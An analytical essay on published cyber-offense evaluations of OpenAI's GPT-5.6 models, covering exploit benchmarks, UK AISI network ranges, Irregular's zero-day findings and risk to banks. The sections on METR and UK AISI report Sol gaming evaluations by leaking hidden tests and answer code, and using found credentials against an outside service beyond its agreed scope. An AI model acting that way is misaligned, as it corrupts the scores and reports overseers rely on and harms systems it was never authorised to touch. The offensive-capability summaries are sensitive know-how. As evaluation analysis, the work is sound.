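Scores also change from one OpenAI report to the next, so only comparisons within a single report are worth much. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave GPT-5.5's results as 25.95% on ExploitGym and 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro. A few weeks later, OpenAI reported 15.1% and 45.8% for the same model. Different time limits, benchmark versions or settings might explain this. Anyone who compared Sol's two-hour score from July with GPT-5.5's score from June would conclude that Sol was no improvement.

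### VulnLMP and the case for "below Critical"

VulnLMP is the only one of the six tests that OpenAI ties to the Critical rating. The model gets the source code of widely used, hardened programs, but isn't given a known flaw. It also gets software that lets it pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. In June, OpenAI named Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, as two of the targets.

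The model has to do much of what a professional researcher does. It chooses which part of an enormous program to examine, writes tools for that part, and sorts through the resulting crashes. Most crashes are useless to an attacker. If a browser crashes when it opens a malformed image, a safety check may have worked as intended, or the program may have run out of memory. But the image may have overwritten a neighbouring object, in which case an attacker may be able to control what it overwrites. To find out, the model reduces the image to the bytes that cause the crash, reproduces the crash and works out why it happened.

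OpenAI counts a finding as more than a lead only if it includes a result that others can reproduce, control runs, and proof of a security effect from a verifier the model can't control.

By this standard, Sol did well on the early and middle parts of the path. It kept up research campaigns for days and wrote working test inputs and explanations of what had gone wrong. In the strongest runs, it found credible memory-safety flaws in hardened software and sometimes built a controlled primitive, a way to read memory, change it or disrupt the order in which the program runs its instructions. Sol built a primitive from one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to use to crash the program.

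Sol didn't independently produce a full-chain exploit or any other Critical-level result that the verifier confirmed. OpenAI says Sol was limited mainly by its judgement rather than by how widely it searched. It had trouble deciding which leads were worth a long effort, turning crashes into exploit primitives, and discarding bugs that could never give an attacker control.

Poor judgement of this kind wastes a lot of time. Suppose a campaign produces 200 crashes, three of which could lead to control, and each takes a day to investigate properly. Someone who picks crashes at random will need about 50 days on average to reach the first useful one, while a researcher who can quickly and correctly dismiss 180 of them will need about five. The random picker would need about ten times the computing power to match that.

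OpenAI treats VulnLMP as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one, and the definition of Critical supports that reading. Its zero-day test requires a model to develop working exploits in *many* hardened systems without human help. Sol produced no complete attack on Firefox. A single one would have been alarming but would not clearly have met the test, so Sol fell short by some margin.

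However, OpenAI doesn't say how many programs, campaigns or leads there were, or how much the search cost. These omissions are serious because a longer run of failures is stronger evidence that Sol's success rate is low. If Sol failed in ten independent campaigns, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% per campaign at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred failures, that limit would fall to about 3%. Outsiders can't calculate the actual limit without knowing the number of campaigns.

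It is also unclear how much help Sol had. OpenAI writes that the campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time" but doesn't say who or what redirected them. If people did, Sol's successes were not fully autonomous, and its failure to finish a chain would be more reassuring because it failed even with help.

VulnLMP is also a poor test of the other route to Critical, which is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI's own tests barely address this kind of attack, which may depend more on stolen passwords and lateral movement than on a new browser exploit.

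The preview card of 26 June already contained the same account of VulnLMP. OpenAI didn't add the missing numbers for the public launch or in its August additions to the web version.

### Whether "did not" means "cannot"

OpenAI has described the central finding in two ways. In June it wrote that Sol "did not autonomously produce" a full-chain exploit "under the conditions tested". The July system card says that Sol and Terra "were unable" to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The July wording sounds like a limit on the models' ability, which is harder to establish than what happened in the tests, because the models might do better with a different set-up.

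One reason for doubt is that models often stop too soon. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, ran two freely downloadable models on ExploitBench with a limit of 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. Without intervention, the models ended more than 90% of their runs early, often after concluding that further progress was impossible. The researchers told them to continue, and cleared their working notes whenever they kept trying to stop. They also had the models record steps as unproven rather than impossible.

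On 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, the score of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the models, rose from 32.4% to 67.0% without retraining. In other runs, where the researchers did not change the notes, MiMo later completed 13.7% of the steps it had declared impossible.

This weakens an argument Lee and Brumley made in May. They noticed that failing models usually stopped with turns to spare, and inferred that the models lacked the necessary reasoning rather than time. But a model that wrongly believes a task is hopeless will also stop early.

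The lesson applies less strongly to VulnLMP, because OpenAI had already let Sol work for days on many parallel lines of investigation, with some redirection. Kang and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as runs grew longer and were smaller on the harder flaws. Still, they improved results by changing how a model treats its own dead ends, and OpenAI says Sol's main weakness is a closely related kind of judgement. A better harness might therefore fix part of that weakness.

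A test by the security researcher Pedhapati shows how much the settings can matter. He is a co-founder of Hacktron, a security firm that works with OpenAI. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, he describes giving Sol the source code of a recent version of V8 and asking it to build an exploit from flaws that V8's developers had since fixed. At medium effort, Sol got stuck and he stopped the run. In ultra mode, it succeeded after three days, with what he calls "limited nudges", and opened the calculator program on his computer.

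This doesn't refute OpenAI's finding, because the flaws were N-days, a human gave some help, and the steps he describes break out of V8's sandbox but don't attack the browser's outer sandbox. He also reports only one successful run. But a tester who had tried only the medium setting could have concluded that Sol couldn't do it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its VulnLMP runs used ultra mode.

Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI trained Sol to turn down prohibited requests, so when Sol doesn't finish an exploit chain, it may have refused or it may have been unable to. When OpenAI measured in August how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, including exploit chains, Sol completed only 2.0% even for approved defenders, for whom the company switches off its system-level guardrails. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it tested with "reduced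 safeguards", but it's unclear from this whether Sol still had its trained refusals during VulnLMP. Sol does build exploits in some settings, as its score of 73.5% on ExploitBench shows.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by giving Sol extra training and announced on 10 August, went further than Sol. It found two previously unknown V8 flaws that an attacker could chain together to escape the engine's sandbox, and a way to run code remotely in a popular database. OpenAI still rated it below Critical. Ordinary users cannot retrain Sol this way, so these results don't show what Sol itself could do in July, but they do suggest that extra training could overcome some of its limits.

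Some of OpenAI's models also broke into real outside systems during hacking tests in July, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model.

OpenAI's June caveat about people combining a model with other tools is especially important for VulnLMP because other people have the skill Sol lacked. A professional exploit developer can look over a list of leads, choose the two worth pursuing and return them to the model. Conventional tools could do some of this by sorting crashes automatically. OpenAI can reasonably say that Sol, working alone, was below Critical in July, but it has published much less evidence about what Sol could do with an expert choosing the leads.

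The finding for Terra and Luna is less direct. OpenAI didn't report running VulnLMP on either model, and relied on their smaller size and lower scores on tests such as Capture the Flag. Capture the Flag is weak evidence because all the scores are close to the maximum. ExploitBench is better evidence, since Terra trailed Sol by 20 points, and Luna trailed it by 40.

### What fewer tokens are worth to an attacker

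When OpenAI announced the preview, it said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens, the text a model generates as it works. The July scores of 73.5% and 74.2% support the claim that the two models are competitive. OpenAI also reported that Sol beat GPT-5.5 by more than 25 points with a similar number of output tokens.

Efficiency matters to attackers because they pay for failed attempts too. If each attempt costs $200 and one in ten works, a working exploit costs $2,000 on average. Cutting the price of an attempt to a third lowers that to about $670, even if the model is no more skilled. An attacker with a fixed budget can then try three times as many targets, or spend three times as long on one.

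Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview cost an average of $203.93 per run and GPT-5.5 cost $51.40. At three runs for each of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws on which it ran code. Google's public contest offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for such a flaw. These computing costs would not deter a criminal group with a valuable target.

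However, using a third of the output tokens does not cut the cost to a third, because the user also pays for input, and a model on a long task repeatedly rereads its notes, source code and earlier results. Pedhapati's successful run used about 2.1 billion tokens, of which 6 million were output. At Sol's list price, the output would cost about $180 out of a total bill of $1,596.89. Cutting the output by two-thirds would have saved him relatively little unless the input shrank too.

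Outside evidence on cost is also less favourable to OpenAI's claim. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security lab Irregular, reports that each success with Sol cost about the same as with GPT-5.5 or slightly more on the lab's own challenges, which involve current software and hardware. OpenAI's claim is based on tests that used known V8 flaws and supplied the patch, so the model could spend its tokens on building the exploit. The claim may not hold for work in which most leads fail.

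Terra may save more money for attackers who don't need Sol's full ability. It beat GPT-5.5 on Capture the Flag, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, and OpenAI priced it half as high.

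## Tests by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators tested some things that OpenAI's own tests did not, such as lateral movement and the success rate for finding new flaws. Irregular had Sol attack current software and devices. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had it attack simulated company networks. METR (2026), a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, gave Sol software tasks rather than hacking tasks but found a problem that could affect almost any test score.

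None of these groups was fully independent of OpenAI, which gave them access to the model. METR published its report on 26 June, the day the preview opened, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. METR writes that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI included the results from Irregular and UK AISI in its system card of 9 July.

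### New flaws in current products

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is closer to real vulnerability research than most tests. The targets are ordinary products with their production defences in place and no planted flaws. Irregular sets a goal it can check, such as running code outside a sandbox, and the model has to work out how to reach it without being told where to look. Before each run, Irregular predicts how hard the challenge will be and assigns it to one of four levels.

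| FrontierCyber level | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 3 of 69 (4%) |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 11 of 205 (5.4%) |

The totals differ slightly because Irregular did not always have the same devices available. Sol's success rate was nearly double GPT-5.5's but only about four percentage points higher, and Irregular described Sol as "slightly stronger". The gap could be due to chance, since two equally good models would show a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

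At a success rate of around 10%, an attacker using Sol would usually fail to break into one particular company's database, but an attacker with no particular target would have 19 products to choose from. Irregular stresses that each success compromised a current, commonly used system.

Sol found several zero-days during the tests. The lab reported them to the products' makers and describes them only in general terms, because some products may still contain them. One is in a widely used open-source database server. An attacker with only a restricted, read-only account can use it to run operating-system commands with the server's privileges, and then read or change data that the account should not be able to reach. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit this flaw.

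Another vulnerability affects several current phone models from a major manufacturer, including phones with the latest security updates. If the owner installs a malicious app, the app can read, change or delete other apps' files without any further action by the owner. Sol found the vulnerability by listing the phone's applications and working through the components that handle downloads, the clipboard and media.

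OpenAI describes what appear to be the same two flaws more mildly in its system card. It mentions that read-only users of the database could modify and delete data, but not that they could run commands on the server. For the phones, it mentions that other apps' data could be read, but not that it could be changed or deleted.

A third case shows how little time a published fix can leave defenders. Irregular asked Sol to escape from a sandboxed runtime, a program that runs other people's code in isolation. Sol found a bug fix in the runtime's public source code that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It correctly inferred that the fix closed a security hole still present in the installed version. Sol had a working exploit chain five hours after the developers added the fix. The fix did not appear in an official release for about another four days, so even the most diligent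 users would have been exposed in the meantime.

GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the zero-days. Irregular therefore concludes that Sol had not crossed a new threshold here, which weakens the case that Sol was uniquely dangerous. Delaying Sol could still slow attackers who would have gained from its higher success rate, but people had been able to use GPT-5.5 to find these particular flaws since April, subject to whatever safeguards it had.

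The zero-days also suggest that Sol is closer to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold than the VulnLMP results alone would indicate. Sol completed no attack on its own in VulnLMP, but in these tests it completed several against widely used products. OpenAI's "below Critical" rating still fits its definition of Critical, which requires success against *many* hardened systems. Sol solved none of the Elite challenges and few of the Hard ones, and Irregular found "clear limitations against hardened targets".

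### Long operations and single skills

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack with many stages. Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved. Its average success rate across all attempts was 28%, about three percentage points above GPT-5.5's.

The number of scenarios Sol solved, seven of 11, matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught, because one success is enough, while the 28% average success rate matters more to one who will get only one chance. If Irregular gave each scenario the same number of attempts, Sol succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at the seven scenarios it solved (28% × 11 ÷ 7) and in none at the other four.

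This is a large advance since February, when GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's test of long operations. But GPT-5.5 had already made most of this progress, scoring only three points lower than Sol.

Each of the lab's Atomic Challenges tests one skill. Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved all 22 medium and hard challenges at least once, so the suite can hardly show which is stronger. Sol averaged 98% on attacks on simulated networks, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, and 91% on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 92%.

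Sol and GPT-5.5 both did much worse at evasion (avoiding detection by security tools), scoring 56% and 54%. This may be the most important weakness for a real attacker, because a defender who notices an intrusion early can cut it off. It fits Irregular's wider finding that Sol had trouble with operational security, coordinating an attack, and making decisions quickly.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

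In one of its two kinds of test, UK AISI gives models narrow tasks that each require a particular skill, such as taking a program apart or breaking a cipher. The expert tasks, which are the hardest, usually require more than ten years' experience. Sol scored 95.0% (±9.8) on them, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (±11.6).

UK AISI's other tests use cyber ranges, on which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones is a corporate network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts inside the network without passwords. It must find vulnerabilities, steal login details and move from section to section until it reaches a protected database, which takes 32 steps in all. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

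Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In May, UK AISI had reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These results support an unnamed source's description of Sol to Axios as "Mythos-like", at least for this kind of attack. Mythos Preview had also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, but OpenAI's card gives no result for Sol on that range.

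Sol never completed Doing Life, a 23-step range with antivirus software on every machine and old network protocols turned off. It reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI considers the two ranges similar in difficulty overall, so the results suggest that even fairly basic defences can stop a model that is otherwise able to finish such an attack. But Sol came close enough to finishing that a defender would not want to rely on those defences.

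From these results, UK AISI judged that Sol can attack "at least small scale enterprise networks with weak security posture" if an attacker already has access to the network and directs the model to attack it. A weak security posture here means that nobody is actively defending the network, there is little monitoring, and the response to incidents is slow. A delivery firm with one overworked administrator might well fit that description.

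The qualifier "at least" is needed because UK AISI did not find the upper limit of what Sol could do. The institute also warned that its ranges are much smaller and simpler than real company networks. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Sol's mediocre evasion score in Irregular's tests suggests that it would do worse on a monitored network.

### How much ten attempts can show

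Sol succeeded seven times and the other model twice, but with only ten attempts per model, the gap could be due to chance. A Fisher exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

The models made 20 attempts between them, and nine succeeded. If the models were equally good, those nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to pick nine attempts from 20, and in 11,720 of them one model gets at least seven of the successes. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 11,720/167,960, or about 0.07.

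Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in 14. This doesn't mean there is a 7% chance that the models are equal, because that chance also depends on other evidence. The *p*-value of about 0.07 narrowly misses the 0.05 threshold that researchers often use for statistical significance. The result is decent evidence that Sol is better on this range, but weak evidence about how much better. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%.

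One more success can change the *p*-value considerably. In the same May report, UK AISI gave GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10, instead of the 2 of 10 in OpenAI's card. Comparing Sol's 7 of 10 with 3 of 10 gives a *p*-value of about 0.18. If the two GPT-5.5 results came from separate sets of runs, combining them into 5 of 20 would be fair, and the *p*-value would drop to about 0.045. With 20 attempts per model and the same success rates as in OpenAI's card (14 successes against 4), it would be about 0.004, leaving little doubt that Sol's success rate is higher.

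The results on Doing Life add almost no statistical evidence. Three of ten attempts reached step 21, compared with one of ten, and that difference has a *p*-value of about 0.58.

The expert tasks have a similar problem. UK AISI compares models over time on a set of 70 narrow tasks, which includes only eight expert tasks, and each model gets five attempts at each of those. If the institute used the same eight here, Sol's 95% would be 38 successes in 40 attempts and GPT-5.5's 85% would be 34. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on UK AISI's expert tasks in the spring. Its score had therefore risen 13.6 points by July, more than the 10 points separating it from Sol, presumably because the tasks or settings had changed.

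### Why the verdicts on Sol differ

Irregular found Sol on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. UK AISI found that it performed more strongly than GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability", repeating a phrase from its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). These verdicts can all be reasonable descriptions of the same model, even though they sound inconsistent.

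This is partly because long attacks magnify small improvements. If a model succeeds at each step of an attack 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt, it would finish a 32-step attack only about 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power). If its success rate per step rose to 99%, it would finish about 72% of the time. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise its score by only four percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed.

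These made-up numbers happen to be close to the results on The Last Ones, where GPT-5.5 finished 20% of its attempts and Sol 70%. In real attacks, a mistake matters less because a model can often retry the failed step, and some steps are much harder than others. Still, a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, or gives up slightly less often, can do far better on a range with many steps without learning any new hacking technique.

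Reliability doesn't explain everything, since Sol gained only three points on CyScenarioBench, which also consists of long attacks. Sol never finished four of the 11 scenarios, and each of those may contain a step it can't do. If so, getting better at the other steps wouldn't help it finish them. Both models completed The Last Ones at least twice, so it contains no such step for either of them.

FrontierCyber tests whether a model can find a promising weakness in a product that nobody has prepared for the test. Sol's poor judgement about leads, which held it back in VulnLMP, would hurt it here too. ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro require much less of this searching, so Sol could improve by 25 points on those tests but by only four on FrontierCyber.

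OpenAI used "step up" to describe Sol, Terra and Luna together, and didn't say what they were a step up from. Irregular and UK AISI instead compared Sol with GPT-5.5, which was already a strong model. OpenAI's phrase fits Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models, because GPT-5.4 mini was still below High.

The choice of tasks can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges, or 15%, when it was retested on a later version of FrontierCyber. That is more than five points above Sol's first score, a larger difference than the original gap between Sol and GPT-5.5. Sol also did slightly better on the later version's Hard challenges (17%) than on its Easy ones (14%), so the predicted levels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

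Sol was probably better than GPT-5.5 on nearly every outside test that could still distinguish the two models. The improvement was most useful for long attacks on poorly defended networks, and much smaller for finding serious new flaws in real products. "Slightly stronger" understates the result on The Last Ones, but if "meaningful step up" means that Sol could do dangerous things GPT-5.5 could not, Irregular's results offer little support for it.

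### Cheating and what it does to scores

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a human would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR could not get a reliable figure because Sol cheated so often. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests for grading its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

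A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts attempts that involve cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the evaluator excludes the 20 tasks.

For Sol, the choice made an enormous difference.

| How METR treats cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
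|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates vary so widely because METR has few very long tasks, and Sol cheated on some of those that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research work.

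METR notes that the wording of a task and the instructions in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI suggests that Sol's behaviour may come from training that made it follow instructions better and persist for longer. A model trained to persist may keep going after it runs out of permitted methods. This explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because people use Sol for security work, which requires staying within the permitted scope.

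METR's finding doesn't apply directly to the hacking scores. In UK AISI's cyber tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. The institute could read Sol's full reasoning but not GPT-5.5's, so it may have missed some of GPT-5.5's attempts. Cheating therefore doesn't obviously explain why Sol scored higher. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its card how UK AISI scored the attempts, and if the two models really differed by only four successes on the expert tasks, a few wrongly credited ones would noticeably change the gap.

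Cheating is also harder to define in a hacking test, because the goal is to get at something the designers tried to protect. A model that steals the answer from the grading software hasn't shown the skill being tested, but it has shown another that an attacker would value. On one impossible task, Sol used login details it had found to run code on an outside service and set off a security alert at UK AISI. The institute began a later exercise on 25 July, with seven models and 122 runs, and identified 19 events in which models went beyond the agreed scope. Two of these involved Sol, OpenAI reported.

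### Zero Energy, the range Sol never beat

UK AISI built harder ranges after April. On 1 December it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path that the designers had put there for a model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

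GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools in a way UK AISI had not previously seen on its ranges.

Small samples are much less of a problem here because the results do not overlap. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a Fisher exact test comparing 0 out of 3 with 11 out of 11 would give a *p*-value of about 0.003. Irregular's later tests also showed a wide gap. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while Sol solved 34 of the same set. Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

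Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. These flaws make the Astra models' success somewhat less impressive, but they don't explain Sol's failure, which is even clearer if Sol had the same extra access.

Zero Energy also comes much closer than VulnLMP to testing whether a model can plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a broad goal. UK AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Sol's failure on the same range supports the decision to rate it lower, although this evidence came almost five months after Sol became available to the public.

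## The risk to banks, utilities and other sectors with old, connected systems

Banks and water companies can rarely design a secure network from scratch, as the engineers who built Zero Energy could. They depend on software and equipment that earlier staff installed over decades, and many security specialists fear that AI models will find the flaws in these systems faster than the owners can repair them. The specialists made this argument mostly about Anthropic's Mythos, and little of the evidence for it comes from Sol.

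### How one old flaw can do widespread harm

Old systems may contain flaws that nobody has noticed. In Reuters' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026), the security researcher Costin Raiu said that banks rely on products that vendors released decades ago and have updated many times since. He thought Mythos "would have a field day" with certain IBM systems, though he cited earlier research on IBM vulnerabilities, not a test of Mythos.

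Anthropic documented a flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used open-source library for processing audio and video. The flaw had survived for 16 years, even though anyone could read the code. Far fewer people have read a bank's private software, so its flaws could easily last as long.

Old systems are also slow to repair. The parts of a legacy system often depend on one another, so a change to one can affect others and requires extensive testing, according to the consulting firm Deloitte. If a bank installs a patch without enough testing, its payment system could send transfers twice. A utility may have to stop a pump or turbine before it can update the controller.

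A large bank runs dozens of old and new systems at once, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around*. These systems are connected, so an attacker who breaks into a modern web service may be able to reach an old database behind it. Naresh Raheja, a consultant who used to work for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that many banks also use the same vendors and products.

When banks use the same product, a single flaw can expose all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If their risks are independent, there will be about one breach a year on average, and the chance of ten or more in a year is below one in a million. If instead the only danger is a flaw in a product all 100 banks use, the average is still one breach a year, but about once a century attackers get into every bank at the same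 time.

In a May post, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) called such events "correlated failures". It warned that they could disrupt payments, leave banks short of cash and force them to sell assets quickly at low prices. People who can't make payments from one bank may also lose confidence in others and withdraw their money.

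Legacy systems were fragile and connected long before Mythos, and attackers have always been able to look for their flaws without AI. A capable model makes the search cheaper and faster, and lets someone run it on many products at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (30 June 2026), says the main danger to financial stability is this increase in scale, more than any new type of attack.

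### The patching race in numbers

Speed matters because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes before banks have installed it. Suppose a vendor publishes a patch for its banking software, and a bank needs 60 days to test and install it. An attacker who starts work the same day has those 60 days to find and exploit the flaw before the bank is protected.

If the attacker needs 45 days to build an exploit, the bank is exposed for 60 − 45 = 15 days. If a model cuts the work to 3 days, the bank is exposed for 60 − 3 = 57 days, almost four times as long.

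| Time to install the patch | Days exposed if the exploit takes 45 days | Days exposed if the exploit takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 15 | 57 |
| 30 days | 0 | 27 |
| 18 days | 0 | 15 |
| 3 days | 0 | 0 |

In the old situation, a bank that halved its patching time to 30 days would have removed its exposure. In the new one, it would still be exposed for 27 days, and it would have to patch in 18 days just to return to its original level of exposure.

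Three days is a plausible assumption for Sol. Pedhapati's exploit for V8 took that long, and in Irregular's test Sol had a working exploit chain against a sandboxed runtime five hours after the developers added the fix to their public code. Both targets were open source, however, and a patch for closed software gives an attacker less information.

The example also suggests that Sol itself may have changed little, because once attackers are much faster than the people installing patches, making them faster still hardly matters. If GPT-5.5 had already reduced the attacker's work to six days, Sol would have lengthened the bank's exposure only from 54 days to 57.

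The number of flaws matters more. A bank with four such flaws a year, each open for 57 days, has an average of 0.6 open at any time (4 × 57 ÷ 365). With eight flaws the average is 1.2, so the bank usually has at least one way in for an attacker. Sol could significantly raise the number of flaws found, because its success rate on current products in Irregular's tests was nearly double GPT-5.5's.

A zero-day puts the bank in a worse position, because its 60 days don't begin until a defender discovers the flaw, which may be after the attack.

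### How much of the argument was about Sol

The spring warnings were about Anthropic's Mythos, because OpenAI had not yet announced Sol. Reuters published its analysis on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and relied on Anthropic's description of the model and interviews with outside experts. By then, officials in the United States, Canada and Britain had met senior bankers to discuss Mythos. The experts knew a good deal about how banks work, but they were predicting what the model would do to a bank.

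The IMF's May post also relied on Mythos and mentioned a restricted version of GPT-5.5 mainly as an example of giving defenders better tools. The June note by Adrian and colleagues came out four days after the GPT-5.6 preview opened, but its argument is about AI in general.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published the most detailed analysis, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), in July. The paper, by four BIS staff members, discusses Mythos and GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6. It reports that the number of newly published critical vulnerabilities rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25, and then to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

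Those figures need careful interpretation. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that the software industry and the number of security researchers have also grown. The counts end more than five weeks before anyone outside OpenAI's group of testers could use Sol. They also include flaws that defenders found and reported, so a jump partly reflects useful work, but it still gives banks more patches to test.

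Of the summer's documents, only OpenAI's own system card raises this concern about GPT-5.6 specifically. US officials reportedly feared what advanced models in general could do to infrastructure. So when OpenAI delayed Sol, the argument that AI endangers old, connected systems was well developed, but almost nobody had published evidence that Sol made the danger worse than GPT-5.5 or Mythos already had.

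The security firm Searchlight Cyber later gave Sol, in its ultra mode, the source code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the model found an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands into ordinary input. It then found a way to use the flaw to run any code on the server. The work took just over ten hours and cost about $25.

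The researchers had asked for an attack that works without a login. They adapted their prompt from one OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, allowed up to four agents, and told Sol to work for at least six hours. WordPress is not banking software, and one success does not establish how often similar attempts fail. But the result shows that Sol could find a serious, overlooked flaw in common software at a price almost any attacker could afford.

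### OpenAI's three routes to catastrophe

OpenAI plans its safeguards around the danger to these sectors. Its July card lists three kinds of attack that the company treats as potentially catastrophic.

The first is an intrusion into an industrial control system, the computers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. The second is a "wormable" flaw in widely used software, which could let a malicious program copy itself from machine to machine around the world without anyone clicking on anything. The third is a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems.

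These overlap heavily with the argument about legacy systems. A worm is the extreme case of an attack that exploits one flaw in a product many organizations use, and old systems that their owners rarely patch would be among the last to recover.

OpenAI replies that a better hacking model doesn't give an attacker everything such an operation needs. It says mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal organizations lack the technical skills, people, hardware and money to carry out one of these attacks while evading the target's defences. It describes the gains of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as "broad but shallow". The models can do long vulnerability research against targets that are not hardened, perhaps at large scale, but this does "not necessarily collapse the bottlenecks", especially for hardened targets.

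This argument is most convincing for the bank intrusion. Someone who breaks into a payment system still has to understand how the bank approves transfers, find somewhere to send billions of dollars, and move the money again before anyone notices and reverses the transactions. Much of that work takes place outside the computer. The point about hardware also makes sense for industrial attacks, since an attacker trying to damage a particular turbine would want to practise on the same type of controller first.

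Money is less of an obstacle, at least for the hacking itself. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens and costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, or about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These figures may be much too high. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its cyber ranges costs roughly $85 with the slightly older Opus 4.6, and Pedhapati's bill for Sol came to about $76 per 100 million tokens. The difference is probably because AI companies charge much less for text that a model rereads, and a long attack involves a lot of rereading.

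Most attempts on a real product fail, but ten attempts at $76 each cost $760, which any criminal group that seriously threatens international banking can afford.

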